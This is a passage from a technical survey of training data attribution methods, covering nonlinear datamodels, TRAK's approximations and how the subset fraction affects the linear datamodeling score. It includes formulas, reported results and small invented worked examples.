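Overall R² can be high even when the datamodel fits a particular group of examples badly. At α = 0.5, only about one subset in a thousand lacks all ten redundant examples, so the group adds almost nothing to the variance. If a few unrelated examples with additive effects cause the rest of the variation, R² will be close to 1 even though the datamodel misses almost all of the group's effect. The test covers the subsets that are common at the chosen α, so predictions for deliberate removals need a separate test.

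### Datamodels with interactions

When the test finds substantial nonlinearity, one option is a datamodel that can represent it. In their work on tensor network datamodels, Heidari and colleagues replace the sum of weights with a sum of a few products:

$$\hat g(S)=\sum_{r=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(a_{rj}+b_{rj}x_j)$$

Here d is the number of training groups, and a and b are fitted numbers. One product can describe an interaction among all d groups. For example, the function 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₀), which equals 1 when at least one of ten groups is included and 0 otherwise, takes two products. With a separate coefficient for every interaction, the same function would take 1,023 terms. Heidari and colleagues call this version TNDM-CP. A second version, TNDM-TT, links the groups in a chain of small matrices.

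Their main test uses the reasoning task mentioned earlier, with 24 groups of training data. Each question requires two relations that depend on which groups are included, and any one of three interchangeable groups can supply each relation. They included each group independently with probability 0.5, trained a transformer on each subset, and tested the predictions on 256 new subsets. The error in the table is the squared error divided by the variance of the output, or 1 − R².

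| Datamodel | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 |

TNDM-TT reduces the linear datamodel's error by 89%, from 0.669 to 0.071. Most of the linear datamodel's error must come from nonlinearity, because neither a shortage of subsets nor training noise can explain much of it. The linear fit estimates only 24 weights from 1,024 subsets, and doubling the number of subsets barely improved it. Training noise can account for at most 0.071, since no predictor can have an error below the noise. The last row of the earlier table, for an idealized version of this task, gives an R² of 0.40 at α = 0.5, or an error of 0.60. The measured 0.669 is close to that, although the real output is a log probability instead of 0 or 1.

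By the same calculation, the linear error would be about 0.48 at α = 0.2 and 0.97 at α = 0.9. So the size of the improvement over a linear datamodel probably depends on the fraction as well as the task.

A more realistic test used Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on facts that link sports with kinds of music. It used 88 different subsets of ten optional groups of documents. On held-out subsets, R² was 0.579 for the linear datamodel and 0.668 for TNDM-CP, and averaging several TNDM-CP fits raised it to 0.734. This evidence is weaker because R² varied across 15 ways of splitting the 88 subsets, with standard deviations of 0.048 for the linear datamodel and 0.084 for TNDM-CP. Picking the best of eight TNDM-CP fits also gave an R² of only 0.616. Adding pairwise interactions to the linear datamodel lowered R² slightly, to 0.565, perhaps because 88 subsets are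 too few to estimate 45 extra coefficients.

Interactions also matter for simpler models. Heidari and colleagues divided a collection of news articles into ten groups and trained a naive Bayes classifier, which mostly counts words, on every possible subset. They used 512 of the 1,024 subsets for fitting and tuning, and found that the linear datamodel left 48% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.4% for TNDM-CP.

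For earlier polynomial and kernel datamodels, Heidari and colleagues cite Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. A kernel datamodel predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs of similar subsets. Zhang and colleagues measure the similarity of S and S′ as

$$\exp\left(-\gamma\,D(S,S')\right)$$

where D is the number of groups that are in one subset but not the other, and γ controls how quickly the similarity declines. To save computation, they estimate the outputs for fitting from the gradients of one starting model instead of retraining on each subset.

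The training data were divided into 25 groups, and 40 of the 50 subsets sampled at α = 0.9 were used for fitting. Predictions were scored by their rank correlation with the outputs of models trained on the subsets. On two modular arithmetic tasks, the kernel raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.30 and from 0.44 to 0.52. With only 40 subsets for 25 weights, a linear fit can have a large estimation error, so some of the kernel's advantage may come from better control of noise rather than from modeling interactions.

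None of these comparisons repeats a task at several subset fractions. Zhang and colleagues derive how the weights and error of a linear fit depend on the inclusion probability, but their experiments use only one setting per task: a probability of 0.9 for arithmetic, subsets of seven of the ten tasks for reinforcement learning, and subsets of four of the 50 examples for prompts. Because the tasks also differ, their results can't show how the fraction affects the benefit of a kernel.

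Because these results come from groups, they are also limited as evidence about individual examples. Removing half of 24 groups can easily remove every source of a relation, but a relation that appears in hundreds of 50,000 individual examples will almost certainly survive when half of the examples are removed. The same α can therefore produce strong interactions among groups and very weak ones among single examples.

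Nonlinear datamodels are hard to extend from groups to single examples because the number of possible pairwise interactions rises from 276 for 24 groups to about 1.25 billion for 50,000 examples. If a linear datamodel fits badly, a practitioner could first try a margin or log-odds output and another subset fraction. If the fit is still poor, they could divide the data into a few dozen meaningful groups and fit a datamodel with interactions between the groups.

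## Where the subset fraction enters TRAK

Unlike a datamodel, TRAK does not fit a regression over subsets. Changing the subset fraction α therefore changes the models whose gradients TRAK uses, but not the formula.

### Turning a network into a logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts log-odds as a weighted sum of input features. In 1981 the statistician Daryl Pregibon published a formula that approximates how removing one training example would change such a model, without refitting it. Park and colleagues approximate a neural network with a logistic regression to use this formula.

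TRAK first chooses the output, which for a classifier is f(z; θ), the log-odds of the correct class of example z under a model with parameters θ. If p is the probability of that class, the usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of a two-class logistic regression. This holds for any number of classes.

Next they linearize the output around the trained parameters θ\*:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)$$

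The gradient ∇f has one entry per parameter. In this approximation the output is linear in the parameters, and the gradients serve as the input features of a logistic regression.

A gradient can have millions of entries, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to reduce it to k numbers. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10. This projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and the linearized model's behavior during training depends on the gradients only through these products.

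Pregibon's formula then removes example i from the loss and takes one step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum lies. With g for a projected gradient and f₋ᵢ for the output after the removal,

$$f(z)-f_{-i}(z)\approx\frac{g(z)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i},\qquad H=\sum_{l}p_l(1-p_l)\,g_l g_l^{\top}$$

The numerator is large when the gradient of example i resembles the target's and the model's prediction of example i's class is uncertain. The inverse of H gives less weight to directions that many training gradients share. Park and colleagues drop the denominator because it had no effect on accuracy, and they drop the factors p(1 − p) from H because including them lowered accuracy.

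Finally, they average over m models and shrink the result:

$$\tau_i(z)=T_t\left[\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j(z)^{\top}(\Phi_j^{\top}\Phi_j)^{-1}\phi_j(z_i)\right)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_{ij})\right)\right]$$

- τᵢ(z) is the score of training example zᵢ for the target example z.
- Model j has parameters θⱼ and trains on its own random subset of αn examples.
- φⱼ(z) = Pⱼᵀ∇f(z; θⱼ) is the projected gradient, where Pⱼ is a random matrix with one row per parameter and k columns.
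- Φⱼ is the n × k matrix whose rows are the projected gradients of all n training examples under model j.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model j assigns to the correct class of training example i.
- T_t moves every score toward zero by t and sets scores smaller than t in magnitude to zero.

The first average measures similarity between the two examples, and the second measures the remaining loss on the training example. On CIFAR-2, which contains the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, the formula without shrinkage had an LDS of 0.499. Leaving out the inverse matrix lowered this to 0.056, and leaving out the loss factor lowered it to 0.391. Averaging the product of the two factors, instead of averaging each factor separately, gave 0.416.

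Shrinkage helped only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues choose how many scores stay nonzero by checking which number gives the best predictions of the outputs of TRAK's own models, provided there are at least 20. This number is the only part of TRAK that they fit to differences between subsets.

### The training fraction and the formula

Park and colleagues train TRAK's models at α = 0.5, the same fraction they use for their evaluation subsets, although their algorithm accepts any fraction up to 1. The evaluation fraction affects the linear datamodeling score but has almost no effect on TRAK's attribution scores.

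TRAK's formula does not include the subset fraction α. It approximates the effect of removing one example from the training set of whichever model it is applied to. When the models are trained on all the data, it estimates leave-one-out influence. When they are trained on random subsets, the average over models approximates the example's average marginal effect, or datamodel weight, at the α used for training. Park and colleagues give this connection as a reason for using random subsets, in addition to better handling of duplicates. If every approximation in TRAK were exact, averaging over many models trained at α = 0.5 would reproduce the datamodel weights at α = 0.5.

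The TRAK paper doesn't compare models trained on subsets with models trained on all the data. Its ablations vary the projection, the number of models, the length of training and the terms of the formula, but not the training fraction. The expected benefit for duplicated examples is therefore plausible but untested in the paper.

Evidence from image generators doesn't settle the question either. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) improved TRAK's LDS by taking gradients from several models, each trained independently on a random half of the data, but using more models would probably have helped at any fraction.

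### Examples that a model never saw

Each model scores all n training examples, including those outside its subset. The removal formula strictly applies only to examples the model trained on, but Park and colleagues found that using each model to score every example worked marginally better than using it to score only its own subset.

A short calculation suggests why this works. If we add an unseen example to the training set and take one Newton step, the estimated change in the target's output has the same numerator as before, but the denominator has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. TRAK drops the denominator, so it gives the same estimate for adding an unseen example as for removing a seen one.

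The loss factor, however, depends heavily on whether the model was trained on the example. Suppose models must memorize an unusual photograph to classify it well. If they assign its correct class a probability of 0.98 after training on it and 0.2 otherwise, its loss factor is 0.02 or 0.8, respectively. An ordinary photograph might get 0.98 either way, because the model can learn the same thing from similar images.

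If all the models train on the full data, both photographs have a loss factor of 0.02. At α = 0.5, the ordinary photograph's loss factor is still 0.02, but the unusual one's averages 0.41. Training on half the data can therefore raise the scores of memorized examples relative to the rest, even without duplicates. These probabilities are invented, and we would need experiments on real models to measure the size of the effect.

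With few models, some examples are not in any subset. *DsDm* (2024) computed TRAK scores from four language models, each trained on a random 38% of a large collection of web text. If the four draws were independent, about 15% of the examples were in none of them. TRAK still scores these examples, but only by estimating the effect of adding them to the training set.

### Two copies of a photograph

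The two copies of the hairless cat show why TRAK at α = 0.5 need not match a datamodel at the same fraction. Suppose again that the loss factor is 0.8 for a model trained on neither copy and 0.02 for a model trained on at least one. About a quarter of the subsets contain neither copy, so the average loss factor is 0.215 for each copy. The average for a unique photograph with the same effect would be 0.41.

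So far TRAK agrees with the datamodel. At α = 0.5, each copy has a datamodel weight of 2, and the unique photograph would have a weight of 4. The loss factor for a copy is also about half that for the unique photograph.

But the similarity factor is also lower for duplicates, so TRAK discounts the redundancy twice. The matrix Φⱼ includes both copies for every model, whether or not that model trained on them. If no other training example shares their gradient direction, the inverse matrix gives each copy half the similarity of a unique photograph. Each copy's TRAK score is then about 26% of the unique photograph's score, compared with 50% in the datamodel.

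Real gradients overlap in more complicated ways, so the mismatch could be smaller or go in the other direction. Linearization adds another difference, because a network may learn a new feature when the first photograph of a hairless cat is added to its training set, whereas the linearized model can only reweight the gradients it already has.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK scores on CIFAR-10 with the weights of datamodels fitted at α = 0.5. Among training images with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. Three other gradient-based methods had correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Estimation errors in both sets of scores lower the correlation, but TRAK's top examples still can't be treated as the examples with the largest datamodel weights.

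In a small ensemble, every model may also have trained on at least one copy. At α = 0.5, the chance of this for a pair of duplicates is 24% with five models and 6% with ten. For ten interchangeable examples, it is still 91% with 100 models. Training on half the data can therefore help with pairs and triples, but larger redundant groups would need a lower fraction, which would make the models less accurate.

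### What more models add, and what they cost

On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five, and ablations with 100 models gave 0.50 to 0.52. Vary and colleagues explain this kind of growth by treating differences between the scores from separate models as noise. Let c be the variance of this noise in one model's predictions, divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions. The correlation with the true outputs is then proportional to

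$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c/m}}$$

The scores for one and five models imply that c is about 33. The formula then predicts 0.48 for 100 models, close to the measured values, and 0.56 for an unlimited number. Five models reach only about a third of this limit. The calculation is approximate because TRAK multiplies two averages and the experiments differed slightly. Models trained on smaller subsets may vary more, in which case a lower α would need a larger ensemble.

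Most of the gain doesn't seem to require a new subset for each model. Park and colleagues compared 100 independent CIFAR-10 models with 100 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from five training runs. Using the checkpoints reduced the number of different subsets from 100 to five but lowered the LDS only from 0.355 to 0.329. This suggests that the ensemble mainly averages out noise. But the LDS is an average over many test images, so it could hide a larger loss on the few targets that depend on duplicates.

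The next table gives the computing time Park and colleagues measured on a single A100 processor. In QNLI, a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TRAK LDS | Datamodel models | Datamodel minutes | Datamodel LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
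| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK was 125 to 275 times faster in these comparisons and also more accurate. Datamodels can overtake it, but only with much more computation.

Lowering the training fraction saves less time in TRAK than in a datamodel, because computing the gradients of all n examples takes the same time at any α. Judging from the datamodel figures, each QNLI model takes about 8.8 minutes to train, so training accounts for about 88 of TRAK's 640 minutes. Doubling the training data would add about 14% to the total time on QNLI and, by the same calculation, about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet.

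Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, looked for ensembles that need less compute. They trained a few models on random halves and made variants of each by switching off random units (dropout). On small image datasets, five models with dropout variants had a higher LDS than 25 independent models and took 80% less time to train. All the variants of one model share its subset, so these ensembles also contain only five subsets.

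One study of a music generator trained a single model on all the data, then fine-tuned three small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, each on a random half. This matched the LDS of five independently trained models with 78% less training time. But every variant starts from a model that has already seen every example, so the ensemble no longer corresponds to α = 0.5. The similar LDS is further evidence that the score is not very sensitive to the training fraction.

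### Where the approximations lose accuracy

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyze the steps separately, using exact leave-one-out influence as the ground truth. They find that the one-step removal formula adds negligible error, but linearization can add an error as large as the influence itself. TRAK can therefore get the exact ranking wrong, though linearization still preserves the gap between training examples closely related to the target and unrelated ones.

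Projection can close this gap. Projecting from d parameters to k dimensions shrinks strong influences by a factor of about k/d, but weak ones by only about √(k/d). Tong and colleagues simulated a model with 200 parameters and divided the 5th percentile of scores for related examples by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearization. It fell to 0.89 when k was a quarter of d and 0.42 when k was a tenth of d, so the two groups overlapped.

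Their main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most neural networks. Park and colleagues' image classifiers have millions of parameters, so k is at most about 1% of d, yet TRAK predicts their outputs fairly well. The number of independent gradient directions may be a better guide than d to how large k must be. Hu, Hu and Ma (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that an unregularized projection preserves influence exactly only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. With 50,000 training gradients, that rank could be as high as 50,000, well above the 20,000 dimensions used for CIFAR-10. Regularization lowers the k required by damping the directions with little curvature.

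In the original TRAK experiments, the LDS eventually fell as the projection dimension k increased. Wang, Deng and colleagues (*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, 2025) traced the fall to insufficient regularization. Once they tuned it, larger projections gave better scores. A comparison of training fractions should therefore tune regularization at each α, since a difference caused by poor tuning may otherwise look like an effect of the data.

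How well TRAK performs can also depend on whether it is tested by removing single examples or by retraining on random subsets. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods both ways. On neural networks, TRAK did about as well as chance at predicting the effect of removing single examples, but much better than chance on the LDS. On logistic regression it did well at both. A good LDS is therefore no evidence of accurate leave-one-out predictions. The result doesn't prove that TRAK's individual scores are wrong, though, because training noise can hide the effect of removing one example from a network's training set.

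### Comparing TRAK with other methods

Recent studies usually run TRAK with few models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used five models for a small language model and ten for an image classifier. Khaddaj and colleagues used three language models, each trained on a different random subset, to score 80 million training examples. Averaging over so few models removes much less noise than averaging over the 100 in Park and colleagues' ablations.

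Vary and colleagues still train TRAK's models on random halves of the data, but for EK-FAC, TracIn and SOURCE they use models trained on all of it. EK-FAC is an influence-function method that approximates the curvature efficiently, TracIn adds up gradient similarities over training, and SOURCE approximates training in segments.

These are reasonable ways to run each method, but they complicate comparisons. TRAK's models are trained on the same fraction of the data as the evaluation subsets, while the other methods use models trained at α = 1 to predict what happens at α = 0.5. A difference in LDS between TRAK and EK-FAC could come from the formulas, the training fraction or the size of the ensemble. Running both methods on the same models, once at α = 0.5 and once at α = 1, would show how much the training fraction contributes.

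## Choosing the subset fraction when scoring a method with the LDS

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. The subset fraction α determines how much of the data is left out, and therefore how large a change the method has to account for. It also affects how much of the variation between retrained models comes from the data rather than from training noise.

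### The formula on six subsets

For a target example z, let τᵢ(z) be the score that a method gives to training example i. The evaluator draws M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of αn examples each, trains R models on each subset, and averages their outputs on z. With f̄(Sⱼ) for this average, the score for one target is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho_s\left(\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \big(\bar f(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

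where ρ_s is the Spearman rank correlation. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdⱼ²/(M(M² − 1)), where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. The published LDS is the average over many targets.

Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, with attribution scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2. At α = 0.5 there are six possible subsets. The outputs below are invented and cover two training runs for each subset.

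| Subset | Sum of scores | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| A, D | 1 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| B, D | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, D | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |

The two rankings are the same except that the first and second subsets are swapped, as are the fourth and fifth. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The same attribution scores would give an LDS of 0.43 with run 1 alone and 0.94 with run 2 alone.

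Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged. So would adding 5 to every score, because all the subsets are the same size. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the predicted changes have the right magnitude. In *MAGIC*, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale them before plotting them against the true losses.

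### The usual settings

Park and colleagues' choice of α = 0.5, with 100 subsets and five runs per subset, has become a common starting point. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the SOURCE method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, kept both the fraction and the 100 subsets for most of their tests. They varied the number of runs by task, from five for language models to 100 for small regression problems, and used as many as they could because more runs raised the scores. Vary and colleagues trained many more models, all at α = 0.5. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also used α = 0.5 to test methods on a small language model.

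| Evaluation | α | Subsets (M) | Runs per subset (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Bae and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 |
| Bae and colleagues, text tasks | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Kreer and colleagues, language model | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Vary and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 300 | 40 |
| Vary and colleagues, QNLI and WikiText-2 | 0.5 | 400 | 20 |

Papers also differ in which model output they use. Bae and colleagues use the margin for classification, the absolute error for regression and the loss for language modeling. Vary and colleagues use log-odds for classification. Two LDS scores can therefore measure how well methods predict different quantities.

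Half the data is a convenient fraction because random subsets then differ from each other as much as possible. But few people want to know what would happen if they removed a random half of their training data. Ilyas and Engstrom test smaller removals, from 1% to 20% of the examples, which correspond to subset fractions α from 0.99 to 0.8.

### What happens when the fraction changes

Bae and colleagues compared the methods at a range of subset fractions α. SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods at nearly all of them, and the order of the methods was typically the same. The exception was α = 1 − 1/n, where each model is retrained on all but one example and the scores of all the methods fell sharply. Bae and colleagues use this comparison to justify presenting only α = 0.5 for their remaining tasks.

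This is good evidence that α = 0.5 is a reasonable fraction for comparing those methods. It is weaker evidence for a general rule, because the methods all used checkpoints from a single training run, so their estimates had the same starting point. Even at α = 0.5, the LDS was not enough to decide which method was best on CIFAR-10. With ensembles, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS, but it was the best at finding examples whose removal would flip a prediction.

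Ilyas and Engstrom found the opposite pattern near α = 1. Their method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training run to calculate exactly how the output changes with the weight of each training example. At α = 0.99, it had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's scores declined as they removed more of the training data, up to 20%, but remained well above those of existing methods.

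The difference lies mostly in the training noise. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so retrained models differ from the original only because of the missing examples. A linear estimate made at the full training set should then be most accurate when few examples are removed, which is what they found. In Bae and colleagues' tests, the retrained models have different seeds, and the effect of one missing example is tiny compared with the differences between seeds.

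Fixing the seed also means that the LDS tests whether a method predicts how one particular model would have turned out, while TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict the average over seeds. If removing an image raises the loss under one seed and lowers it under another, a method that predicts the average effect correctly can still be wrong about both models. Part of MAGIC's lead could come from this mismatch. The approach also needs a training procedure whose outputs change smoothly with the data weights, and the outputs of standard procedures often don't.

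In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the comparison with an open-source library. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to score four methods on 50 targets.

| Method | LDS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

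TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets. Quirke and colleagues confirm MAGIC's large lead with independent code, but they neither vary the subset fraction nor state which one they used, which makes the other rows hard to interpret. Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on the same kind of task, using an ensemble of ten models, half-size subsets and five runs per subset. The ensemble, the repeated runs and the subset fraction could all contribute to the gap between 0.257 and 0.464.

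Of the work covered here, only Kreer and colleagues report seeing the ranking of two methods change. Their Bayesian influence function makes small random changes to a trained model's parameters and measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10, they retrained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with 100 subsets and one run per subset, and repeated the experiment five times. They also varied the size of the pool they drew the subsets from. EK-FAC was slightly ahead with more data, within the margin of error, and the Bayesian method was slightly ahead with less. Both always beat a simple comparison of gradients and TRAK, which used only one model.

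This reversal can't be attributed to α alone. A smaller pool makes each example more important whatever the fraction, and all the methods scored higher as the pool shrank. The retrained models were also trained for only one pass through their data, compared with eight for the model being explained.

Another complication is that Kreer and colleagues give a different formula for the LDS. It correlates predictions and losses across test images for each subset, then averages over subsets, while the usual formula correlates them across subsets for each image. A method could score well under their formula by predicting which images are difficult for every model, even if it couldn't predict the effect of changing the subset.

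The LDS varied substantially across their five repeats, but the methods' scores mostly rose and fell together. To compare two methods, an evaluator should therefore score both on the same retrained models and look at the difference between their scores in each repeat, because overlapping error bars on the separate averages can hide a consistent difference.

### When the test favors one kind of score

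Even without noise, which of two methods scores higher can depend entirely on α. Suppose ten redundant examples raise the output by 1 in total if the subset contains any of them, and an unrelated example raises it by 0.2. One method's scores are the exact datamodel weights for α = 0.1, and the other's are the exact weights for α = 0.5. The table gives the ordinary correlation between each method's summed scores and the true outputs when each example enters the subset independently.

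| Scores assigned by the method | Tested at α = 0.1 | Tested at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights for α = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Exact weights for α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Each method accurately estimates what it sets out to estimate. The ten examples account for nearly all the variation at α = 0.1 and very little at α = 0.5, so giving them large scores helps at α = 0.1 and hurts at α = 0.5. This is an extreme case. The stable order that Bae and colleagues found suggests that the ranking of gradient methods applied to the same model is less sensitive to α, perhaps because their scores are more alike than the two sets of weights here.

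The risk is greater when a method has a subset fraction of its own. TRAK, for example, usually trains its models on half the data. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) continues training many copies of a trained model on random subsets with small perturbations, and uses the correlation between two examples' losses across the copies as the attribution score. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher LDS than TRAK and another method based on compressed gradients, and did about as well as EK-FAC. The method's subset size is set separately from α in the evaluation. Readers need both values to judge whether a method has an advantage because the two happen to match.

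### Why scores fall as α approaches 1

A method's LDS can fall at high fractions even if its attributions are just as good. Suppose the output is exactly linear, so that each example i adds wᵢ to it. Over random subsets of size αn, the variance of the output is

$$\sigma_F^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\bar w)^2$$

where w̄ is the average weight. This is the variation that an attribution method can predict. At α = 0.9 it is 36% of its value at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.99 only 4%. The subsets have become so similar that the data explain few of the differences between the models. Different seeds still produce different models, however, so the training noise remains.

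Vary and colleagues calculate the effect on the score. With ν for the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, averaging R runs gives an output with variance σ_F²(1 + ν/R). The noise doesn't change the covariance between outputs and predictions, because it is independent of the attribution scores. The correlation therefore becomes

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}$$

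where ρ is the correlation with noise-free outputs. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the Spearman correlation behaves almost identically here. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal, it equals (6/π)arcsin(ρ/2), and in 220 settings Vary and colleagues found average departures from this relation of less than 0.006.

The estimated median ν is 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for WikiText-2 and 0.19 for QNLI. With five runs per subset, these values multiply the correlation by 0.77, 0.96 and 0.98. So a method can have a lower LDS on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI just because the CIFAR-10 models are noisier. One likely reason is that the QNLI and WikiText-2 models all start from the same pretrained network, while the CIFAR-10 models start from random parameters.

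Vary and colleagues measured these ratios only at α = 0.5. The next table extrapolates the CIFAR-10 value to other fractions, assuming that the output is linear and that neither the weights nor the training noise changes with α. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the noise-free correlation, so it is also the highest correlation that a perfect method could be expected to reach.

| α | Extrapolated ν | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
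|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.43 (measured) | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 87 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 1 − 1/50,000 | 43,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row agrees with the sharp drop that Bae and colleagues saw when they left out single examples. In that row, it would take 62,500 runs per subset to reach the factor that five runs give at α = 0.5. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 at α = 0.99 depends on fixing the seed. In an ordinary test with one run per subset, where the seed varies, even a perfect method would score around 0.11.

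The real values at high fractions could be better or worse than these. Models trained on more data may differ less from seed to seed, but halving the noise variance at α = 0.99 would only raise the factor for five runs from 0.23 to 0.32. Redundancy lowers the factor, because the weights of redundant examples shrink as α rises and leave even less to predict. By symmetry, the extrapolation gives the same factors for α = 0.1 as for α = 0.9, but the assumption of constant weights and noise is especially doubtful at α = 0.1 because the models are so much weaker.

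The entry of 0.48 for single runs at α = 0.5 helps in interpreting some earlier results. Ilyas and colleagues' lasso datamodels had an average correlation of 0.32 with single CIFAR-10 runs, which corresponds to roughly 0.67 with noise-free outputs. TRAK's LDS of 0.355 with 100 models, measured with five runs per subset, would rise to about 0.46 with noise-free outputs.

The same ratio helps separate noise from nonlinearity in the single-run variance that a linear datamodel can't explain. By the earlier estimate, the two together account for 82.5% of the total variance in single runs. A ν of 3.43 means that noise alone accounts for 3.43/4.43, or 77%, of the total, which leaves about 5% for nonlinearity. These figures are approximate because they combine averages and medians from different experiments.

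Attenuation has little effect on the order of methods. For any one target, it multiplies every method's correlation by the same factor, so on average it can't put a worse method ahead of a better one. But it also brings the scores closer together. If two methods have noise-free correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.077 at α = 0.5 with five runs, and to 0.023 at α = 0.99. With a limited number of subsets, chance can then easily reverse their order. The average over targets can also change, because noisy targets lose more of their correlation and count for less.

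### Correcting for noise and for few subsets

More runs per subset reduce the attenuation, but a fixed budget then covers fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by estimating the noise and correcting for it.

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance between the runs on each subset, and average these variances over all subsets.
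3. Calculate the variance of the subsets' average outputs, and subtract the noise variance divided by R.
4. Use this smaller variance when calculating the correlation with the summed attribution scores.

In theory, halving the error bound takes about eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging, even with the best division between runs and subsets, but only four times as many with the correction.

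In their CIFAR-10 experiments, applying the correction to two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging 20 runs. To compare a new result with older ones, they can add back the noise expected with five runs. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS from two runs per subset, at the same accuracy and with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The correction needs a reasonable number of subsets. In the example with six subsets above, the estimated noise variance of one run is 1.53, and the correction raises the ordinary correlation from 0.88 to 1.13, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. Vary and colleagues' algorithm would cap the value at 1.

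Another bias comes from the number of subsets itself. If the true Spearman correlation is ρ_s, its expected value in a sample of M subsets is

$$\frac{(M-2)\rho_s+3\tau_K}{M+1}$$

Here τ_K is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. For weak positive correlations between normal variables, τ_K is about two thirds of ρ_s, so the sample value is on average too low by a fraction of about 1/(M + 1). That is 20% with four subsets and 1% with 100. Using more targets doesn't help, because all their correlations are too low on average.

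Solving the formula for ρ_s gives an unbiased estimate that needs no further training:

$$\hat\rho_s^{\,\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho_s-3\hat\tau_K}{M-2}$$

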